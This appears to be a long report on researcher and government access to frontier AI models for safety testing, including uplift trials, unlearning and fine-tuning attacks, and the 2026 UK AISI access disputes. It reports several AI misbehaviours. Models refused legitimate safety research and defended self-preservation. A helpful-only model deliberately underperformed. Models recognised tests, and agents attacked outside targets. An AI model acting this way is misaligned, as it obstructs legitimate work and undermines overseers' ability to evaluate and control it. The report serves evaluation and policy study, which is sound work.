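Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the ratio of the model group's completion rate to the internet group's could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. More people in the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

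Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is likely and a very large one unlikely, but no benefit remains possible. They had planned the trial for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

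Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds each did coding tasks either with models or without them. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 4.16, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper describes the result as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the change in odds.

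The novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. On the long virology exercise, models gave no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

The two trials are compatible, because a model can answer a question about a procedure that a novice still cannot carry out in a laboratory. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both trials used models from 2025. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a test of practical virology, compared with 39.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and an expert average of 22.1%. The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current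 model.

Anthropic has run smaller trials. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues say that the trials found notable uplift, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could change the result substantially. The institute listed no comparable trial by the other six companies it assessed.

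Later trials at Anthropic involved experts. In one, with 20 molecular biology PhDs, those who used a model scored about twice as high as those who didn't. In another, experts using Opus 4.6 wrote laboratory protocols that scored 0.52 on average, while those using the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.61. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the difference may have little to do with the models.

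None of these trials measured the effect of the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because their participants used models with safeguards in place. They report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion seems too strong. They drew the figure largely from participants' free-text answers, so somebody who never mentioned safeguards would count towards the 89.6%. Test questions may also be less likely to trigger a filter than a real attempt to make a weapon. The trial also had no group using unrestricted models, so it cannot show how much better people would have done without the safeguards.

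A direct test would need three large groups: one with the internet only, one with the protected model and one with the unrestricted model. If 5% of people succeeded with the protected model and 10% with the unrestricted one, the test would need about 430 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. Tracking intermediate steps, as they did, would make it possible to find an effect with fewer people.

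### What fine-tuning adds to querying

Turning off refusals and filters may not reveal everything a model has learned. Developers can also use unlearning, which is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. A tester who only types questions may then have trouble telling whether the knowledge is gone or still there but hard to elicit.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small open-weight model. They applied eight existing methods meant to remove the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity.

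The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After one of the more successful unlearning methods was applied, it scored 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 38%, and the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 71%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that unlearning had removed most of the knowledge.

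The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then contributed its own prompt attacks, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of them. Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly reliable cautious estimate of what someone might later achieve with a better prompt. Such an estimate is useful even for models whose weights never leave the developer's servers, because testers cannot try every prompt an attacker might invent.

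Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so part of the gain could be new learning, but most of it probably was not, because the training was very brief and scores tended to return towards the original level. One unlearning method resisted the attacks, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

The main limitation is that every version came from the same small model, and Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't show how much fine-tuning would add for a tester who already has a good helpful-only version of a commercial model. But it gives testers a reason to ask for both fine-tuning access and a helpful-only version when a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge.

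### Models that refuse safety research

Refusals also hinder people trying to make AI safer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) came across this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* while studying whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT‑5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview"). Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran each simulation, playing the human user and making up the results of the tested model's commands. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself. Some projects had ordinary aims, such as better mathematics, while others aimed to make models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report wrongdoing on their own initiative.

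The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but those the researchers checked by hand were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused the safety projects. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT‑5 showed no similar pattern.

Anthropic published figures from a later round of UK AISI's testing, which lasted three working days. Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research tasks in 62% of interactions, Opus 4.5 in 60% and the newer Opus 4.6 in 26%. Opus 4.6 was more willing to accept a user's explanation and often finished the technical work while stating that it disapproved of the research.

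The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Telling a model that it would be the one changed made no difference to the overall refusal rate. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview sometimes defended self-preservation as valid in certain circumstances, objected to taking part in their own training, or said the work was too consequential to do without more human approval. The last two objections are reasonable enough for a model that cannot verify who is giving it instructions, but they still get in the way of researchers with legitimate projects.

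Models have also refused to help UK AISI's staff with their own research. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 helped only after the researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important, and Opus 4.5 Preview refused even then. These are only two incidents, and the researchers call such cases rare.

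Switching off a developer's filters would not stop these refusals, because they came from the models' training. Outside researchers would need a helpful-only version, a more accommodating model or a persuasive explanation. Using another developer's model works only when the model is a tool for the study, not its subject. The models refused most often when the research would limit the autonomy of AI systems. Later models may have improved, as Opus 4.6 did, but in 2026 researchers were also complaining about Fable's filters.

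The refusals also complicate the result on sabotage, because a model that declines a task cannot sabotage it. A 60% refusal rate therefore leaves fewer opportunities to observe sabotage. The simulation recovered some of these opportunities by returning to an earlier point and trying a different approach. A helpful-only version would probably have accepted more tasks, but the researchers would then have been studying the tendencies of a different model.

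### When a helpful-only version misleads

Researchers in a fellowship programme that Anthropic supports compared helpful-only versions of several Claude models, and altered open models, with the ordinary versions. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could serve users better. Several of the models also went along with users' delusions, apparently because training them to accept harmful requests had made them less willing to question anything.

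To find the cause, the researchers themselves trained some models to comply with harmful requests. These models developed many of the same faults, while a similar amount of harmless training did not produce the serious ones. Also training the models to have a coherent character reduced most of the faults, so a helpful-only model need not behave badly. But outside testers seldom know how the developer made the helpful-only model they receive.

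In a propensity evaluation, testing a version that behaves differently from the public model could produce a false alarm about the public model or hide a real fault in it. It is usually better to test the production model with its outer filters off, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 exchange. OpenAI describes relaxing external safeguards as common practice in dangerous-capability testing too.

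A model can still recognise a test after its filters are removed. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one simulated and one real, the model picked out the simulation 80% of the time. Souly and colleagues could read the reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT‑5, so they were less likely to notice if GPT‑5 suspected a test.

Helpful-only versions can also give misleading results in capability evaluations. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 was more likely than the ordinary version to deliberately do badly at arithmetic when a high score would have interfered with a goal it had been given. Testers should therefore record refusals and look for deliberate underperformance even when the developer says the safeguards are gone.

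A helpful-only model's tendencies also matter when people use it for work. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 to conduct and score about 2,400 simulated investigations of each model it compared. If the helpful-only model were too agreeable, or sometimes held back, this could affect the scores of all the models it examined.

### Which version each question needs

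| Research question | Version needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the model help with a dangerous task at most? | Helpful-only, preferably with fine-tuning | Refusals and filters lower the score |
| How much help does an ordinary user get? | Production model, with refusals recorded | The safeguards are part of what the user meets |
| How much do the safeguards reduce that help? | Helpful-only and production versions, on the same tasks | Either score alone leaves the difference unknown |
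| Has unlearning removed dangerous knowledge? | A version that the tester can fine-tune | Prompts may fail to reach knowledge that remains |
| Do the filters catch harmful answers? | Helpful-only model behind the production filters | A model that refuses gives the output filters little to catch |
| Can an attacker get past the whole defence? | Production model with every safeguard on; weaker versions help in developing attacks | Success against one layer does not prove success against all of them |
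| What does the model tend to do when left to choose? | Production model without outer filters, with its reasoning visible | Helpful-only training may change the tendencies |
| Does the model obstruct legitimate research? | Production model, with and without outer filters | The comparison separates trained refusals from blocks by filters |
| Do the safeguards stop novices from gaining dangerous skills? | Production and helpful-only versions, plus a group with only the internet | The trial has to measure both the model's help and the safeguards' effect |

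## Surveys, interviews and expert workshops on researcher access

Researchers outside AI companies can rarely choose which version of a model they test. In interviews since 2023, they have described projects they gave up as a result. The fullest case for restricting their access comes from expert workshops in late 2025 on the risks of granting it.

### Projects that researchers dropped

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) cites a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. This general support for audits does not show which version of the model the experts think auditors should get.

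Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers when GPT‑4 was new. Six worked at universities, four worked at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. Most of the interviews lasted about half an hour.

Seven of the twelve, all of them primarily academics, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. One said their laboratory had settled for other projects to avoid the limitations. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but could not, because they had no practical way to fine-tune a large model.

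Open models were a poor substitute for closed ones at the time. Seven interviewees mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models, which companies kept closed. One was interested in how a model keeps track of variables, such as when a user says that X stands for sunflowers and then keeps referring to X. GPT‑4 did this easily, but the best open models struggled, so the researcher doubted it was worth looking inside those models for the mechanism.

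Eight interviewees also complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. A researcher who saw a worrying behaviour could not tell whether the model had generalised badly from its training or had learned the behaviour from examples in the data.

Bucknall and Trager compared these answers with 66 papers on AI safety. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private organisations, 26 studied the organisation's own models. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models. The sample probably exaggerates the share of company research, because the search began with publications from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then added papers that cited them. Only the interviews could reveal dropped projects, since these leave no paper, and seven interviewees are too few to show how much research the field has lost.

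Safeguards hardly came up. Bucknall and Trager's list of the ways researchers use a model covers fine-tuning and internal activity in detail but has no entry for switching off refusals or filters. Most researchers who evaluated models thought ordinary prompting was enough for their work at the time. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would have offered trusted researchers fine-tuning and sets of related models with different amounts of training, possibly including some with less safety training. The complaints researchers were making about filters by 2026 are therefore fairly new, perhaps because the filters had become much stricter.

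### Developers as gatekeepers

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, covers six developers of closed models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. It draws on the companies' documents and on interviews with researchers, mostly from March and April 2024. Some of the companies' access programmes have since changed, so the report is now more useful as history than as a guide to current programmes.

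Its main criticism was that developers decide who gets access and can favour research that suits their priorities or poses little commercial threat. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT‑4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Anthropic donated credits for its models to an American government scheme that supports AI research, but not for research on model safety. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent body.

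They also describe a large public red-teaming event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through connections designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts. Participants worked on secure laptops and had a process for reporting the faults they found. The models presumably kept their trained refusals, since getting round them was much of the exercise. Still, the event is a precedent for lifting bans, the outermost layer of safeguards, without choosing each tester individually.

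### What each company offers

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies on whether they give safety researchers "deep" access to their models. For Anthropic, it listed only the company's arrangement with Ryan Greenblatt. For OpenAI, it listed only a public service for fine-tuning the company's models by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. It credited DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI for publishing the weights of their best models, and Google DeepMind and xAI for publishing the weights of less capable ones.

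By November the Future of Life Institute had added Alibaba and changed OpenAI's entry to the company's open gpt‑oss models. Anthropic's entry still listed the same single researcher. Neither comparison lists a programme that offers helpful-only models.

Published weights reasonably count as deep access, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing requests. But counting them this way makes the comparison an unreliable guide to how companies treat researchers. The July edition also looked for mentoring and funding and found none at DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu, which all did well on access only because their models were public. Access to DeepSeek's weights is of little help to a researcher worried about the newest Claude or GPT model.

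The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven reviewers assigned the grades and decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The key findings rank OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of external testers, but do not mention helpful-only models.

The evidence also differs between companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers therefore had only public material on those four, while the other five could describe their own conduct. Some of the difference in grades may reflect whether a company answered the questionnaire.

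### Legal and technical safe harbours

Researchers without special access can still attack the public product, but the company may close their accounts. A red-teamer trying to make a chatbot produce something dangerous looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts used to test whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and gave no refunds. Such cases seem fairly rare, as Harrington and Vermeulen note, but researchers may avoid a topic just because they could be banned.

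Longpre and colleagues proposed two forms of protection. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. The main worry in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that allows prosecutions and private lawsuits.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is probably less of a threat to researchers than it was. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to use a computer system do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, someone who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text through an ordinary account has arguably only breached the terms of service. But Harrington and Vermeulen consider the point unsettled. The Justice Department has promised not to prosecute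 good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether that covers a researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a poison.

A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. In one version, researchers register their identity and research plan in advance. If the developer's monitoring flags an account, a reviewer can compare its activity with the plan before deciding whether to suspend it. Longpre and colleagues also wanted independent reviewers to hear appeals promptly, so a wrongly banned researcher would not lose months of work.

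Developers had adopted only parts of this by August 2024. OpenAI promised legal protection for authorised security research. Anthropic made a narrower promise, reserving the right to decide what counted as good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen found no clear legal protection at any of the six companies for safety research, such as making a model give harmful answers. Cohere came closest by allowing adversarial attacks on its models, provided researchers immediately reported any output that broke its rules.

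There has been some progress since. The European code banned retaliation in 2025, and Meta now pays for reports of faults related to catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI and Anthropic offer appeals and individual exemptions, not the automatic protection for registered researchers that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Even a complete safe harbour would not give anyone a helpful-only model. Suppose a researcher registers a plan to measure a model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus, and the developer agrees not to sue or suspend her. The model still refuses her first question, and a classifier may block any answer she does get, so she has to break the safeguards before she can measure that knowledge.

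A researcher who jailbreaks a model could underestimate its capabilities, because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. The developer would have to build another version or change a setting to remove the refusals and filters. A promise not to punish researchers does not commit the developer to doing either.

The safe harbour does have one advantage over special access. Researchers who use the public product do not need to sign a contract like OpenAI's, so they can publish without the company's approval. This makes the safe harbour well suited to studying the safeguards themselves.

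### The security case for restriction

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the think tank RUSI, gives the most detailed account of the dangers. It draws mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google supported the project, but the report states that it does not necessarily represent the company's views. It covers testing of closed models by private evaluators or independent researchers, but not by government bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI.

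An outside test requires a developer to give another organisation access to some of its most valuable property, even though it does not control that organisation's staff, passwords or computers. Those who might exploit this access include foreign states, criminals, competitors and insiders. A spy who could not break into a large AI company might find it easier to break into a small evaluator that the company trusts.

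Access is still risky when testers can only type questions to a model. Someone who collects enough of its answers can use them to train a cheaper imitation, a technique known as distillation. Small pieces of information can also help with a larger attack later. For example, an attacker can use a list of faults that testers have already found to decide where to start.

Deeper access carries more serious risks. A person who can modify a model could remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes it misbehave on a particular signal. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the conversation, a change to the model persists and could affect everyone who later uses it. If the evaluator's access is never properly shut off, an intruder could keep using it long after the test has finished. Once a dangerous capability has spread, there may be no way to take it back, as Bucknall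 and Trager had also warned.

Hurel and her colleagues sort these dangers into seven risk categories, plus weaponisation, which they treat as a possible outcome of the others. They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each danger. Their summary counts six types of access, but the finished matrix splits them into eight rows. The two rows below relate most directly to removing safeguards.

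| Danger | What could happen | Querying the model | Modifying its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or imitates the model from its answers | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about its development to build a similar model | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone plants a backdoor or removes safety controls | Not applicable | High |
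| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | High |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the test should have ended | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Medium | High |

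Modifying a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access in the matrix overall, and this row includes removing safety controls. So on a quick reading, access with safeguards removed gets the worst ratings.

That reading would be wrong for most of the access described so far. A tester who receives a helpful-only model usually only sends it questions, and can't plant a backdoor in the public product. The querying row fits this tester better, but its "medium" rating for weaponisation seems too low, because it apparently applies to a model that still has safeguards to bypass. Querying a helpful-only model should have its own row, with a low risk of manipulation and a high risk of weaponisation.

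### Ratings without incident counts

A "high" rating in the matrix means that the type of access is a main route to the harm, and that the attack would be much harder without it. It is not the probability that an evaluator will be hacked or turn malicious. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and ask developers and evaluators to collect data on what actually happens.

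Most of their real examples involve someone other than an outside evaluator. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, and American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The closest example is from early 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak shows that vetting can fail badly, but Meta had given researchers the weights themselves, which testers of closed models almost never receive.

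Calculating a leak rate requires a count of evaluations as well as a count of leaks, and most developers do not publish how many evaluations they have arranged. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If none of those assessments had led to a leak, the true rate could still be nearly 10% per model at the 95% confidence level. Showing that leaks are rare would take hundreds of evaluations.

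The workshops also largely set aside the kind of incident that is best documented so far. In July 2026, two months after RUSI published its report, models in UK AISI's tests attacked outside targets without direction from a thief or careless employee. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model itself as a third source of danger, but they concentrate on attacks and mistakes by people, and they list no control for an AI agent that leaves its test environment.

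Participants' interests may also have influenced what they said. Developers benefit from rules that protect their trade secrets, and Google both supported the RUSI project and decides who may test its own models. Evaluators need access to do their work, so they have reason to consider the risks manageable. The academics whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed had a similar reason to say that restrictions were holding them back. Participants may still be right, but their interests are a reason to give specific accounts, such as the fine-tuning project that could not go ahead, more weight than general statements about how serious a problem is.

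These sources are not fully independent of one another. Robert Trager co-wrote the 2023 interview study, contributed to the RUSI project and sat on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 panel. Esme Harrington, who co-wrote the Mozilla report, and Kevin Klyman, who helped propose the safe harbours, also contributed to the RUSI project. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of experts would be.

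### Controls, and the reply to the security argument

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for each danger. Developers would be responsible for the technical controls and would share responsibility for nearly all the others with evaluators.

To prevent theft, developers could keep the weights in secure enclaves (isolated hardware that protects what it is processing) and provide work environments that block data export. They could also screen the evaluators' staff, record sessions and require evaluators to destroy their data afterwards. To guard against stolen logins, the report recommends using hardware security keys and assessing the evaluator's own security before the test begins. Credentials should expire automatically, and someone should check for accounts left open after a project ends.

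The report's weaponisation controls matter most for helpful-only models. The developer would vet evaluators and vary their access according to their clearance or the scope of the test. An evaluator who discovered a capability with both peaceful and harmful uses would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. The report also suggests a safe harbour for good-faith research, so its scheme aims to protect both researchers and models. However, evaluators would have to warn only the developer, so a government would not learn of the capability unless the developer told it or another rule required someone to.

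Charnock and colleagues, whose access levels the RUSI report adopts, argue that technical measures and safeguards already used in other industries can probably contain most of the risks of wider access. RUSI's own list gives this considerable support, since it includes expiring credentials, hardware keys and staff screening, which are ordinary practice in companies that handle secrets. Hurel and colleagues do not recommend withholding access either, and want protections matched to the particular test instead of blanket restrictions. Security is therefore a good reason to impose conditions on access, but a much weaker reason to refuse a well-secured evaluator.

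The reply is most convincing about the theft of weights, because they can stay on the developer's servers throughout. It is less convincing about the outputs of a helpful-only model. If the model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a secure enclave will not stop the tester from remembering the explanation. The remaining protection is to choose trustworthy testers and monitor them. A university group may also be unable to afford the screening and secure facilities, whose cost a specialist evaluator can spread over many contracts, so controls meant to make wider access safe could limit it to a few established organisations.

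Some of the controls would also make the tests worse. The RUSI report recommends limited time windows for red-teaming, although evaluators already complain of having too little time. Destroying the data would make it harder to check a disputed result.

Recording sessions creates the sharpest conflict. A developer that reviews every question can notice an evaluator assembling instructions for a weapon, but it can also learn what the test contains and prepare its next model for it. The European code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic says its external evaluations use settings under which it retains no data. Keeping no records protects the test but removes one of the few controls that could catch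 a malicious tester using a helpful-only model. An independent organisation could perhaps hold the records and open them only if something went wrong. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager suggested a trusted intermediary of roughly this kind between developers and researchers, which would enforce the rules on both privacy and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

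## Cases in which a government tester was refused or delayed

Government testers can also lose access for reasons that have little to do with how well they protect a model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it. Later that month, the press reported that the White House wanted American agencies to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before UK AISI received them. By November, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's unreleased models again. Much of the public information about this period, including the American request, comes from unnamed officials.

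### The launch of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

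It may have been the first refusal, but outsiders can't easily check, so an earlier one could have gone unnoticed. In January an MP had asked whether the institute received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on its testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

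Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged the institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 that month in a letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The Indian Express reports that, according to the institute, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that UK AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that the institute could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

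That is a fair defence of the institute's general knowledge of what AI can do, because the leading companies' models tend to improve at about the same time. It is weaker for safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testing Astra's filters reveals very little about Anthropic's.

The committee was already annoyed with De Zoete when he wrote to it. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members were away. Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1.

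Anthropic's launch announcement described the model as available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek version of Politico's later report. Neither statement explains why a government tester should be subject to the same limit as customers, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

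UK AISI was running the previous version, Mythos 5, in the tests that went wrong in late July, even though from 30 June Anthropic could supply it only to approved American organisations. This makes the limit harder to understand. eWeek asked in September why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently, and neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly answered. The July incident might have made somebody more cautious about British testing, but no one has said so.

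UK AISI could presumably still buy access to Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, like any other customer. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, but the institute could only study it with its filters in place. It did not have access to Mythos 5.1, or to either version in the weeks before launch. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 behave this way and was an obvious organisation to check the improvement, but it could not do so before the launch.

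### The American request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

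The request almost certainly happened, because unnamed officials on both sides of the Atlantic gave the same account of it. But Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said publicly only that the institute continued to work closely with both companies and the US government.

The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official added that the developers are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

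The security argument has some merit, but mostly before a model is released. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose American systems before anyone has fixed them, and UK AISI often tests such models with their cyber filters off. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. But Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were already out when Politico published, so withholding them from British testers would have protected American systems only from the versions without filters.

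The claim that the policy was settled is harder to assess. UK AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September, which fits the policy if American agencies had tested it first. But Bloomberg called the request a change of policy.

Nobody has established on the record that the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. By October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* was presenting the connection as fact. The reports do not date the request, so it could have come before or after 1 September.

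The British institute's exclusion was still likely connected to the US government's role in early access. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC had cited two people in August who said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, though the White House called participation voluntary. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the government over who could have Mythos 5.1. But the Financial Times' account is also consistent with Anthropic leaving out the British institute on its own initiative.

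It is also unclear whether the institute got access to the models released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted them as the institute's second setback within a month, but based this on reports of the request. OpenAI did not say whether it had complied with the request, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

### Earlier signs of pressure

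The US government had intervened twice before the September request, first with its June order cutting off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release.

The administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI still limited the release. The article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* says that working with the government on a launch did not seem very voluntary, despite the wording of the June executive order.

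At a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July, Byrne said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. He may have meant access for customers, not testers. But Charlie Maynard, a fellow MP, said that UK AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing period was so short. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee further details. The transcript is in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

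### How access resumed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, allowing developers to share models with UK AISI before release again. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day, Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models, but that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted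 by Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had not listed Google among the companies that received the request, so his example did not show that the other two companies had started sharing models again.

Better evidence came in November, at least for Anthropic. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI was thus again testing a model of the class it had missed in September, but this doesn't establish which version it received or how long it had to test it.

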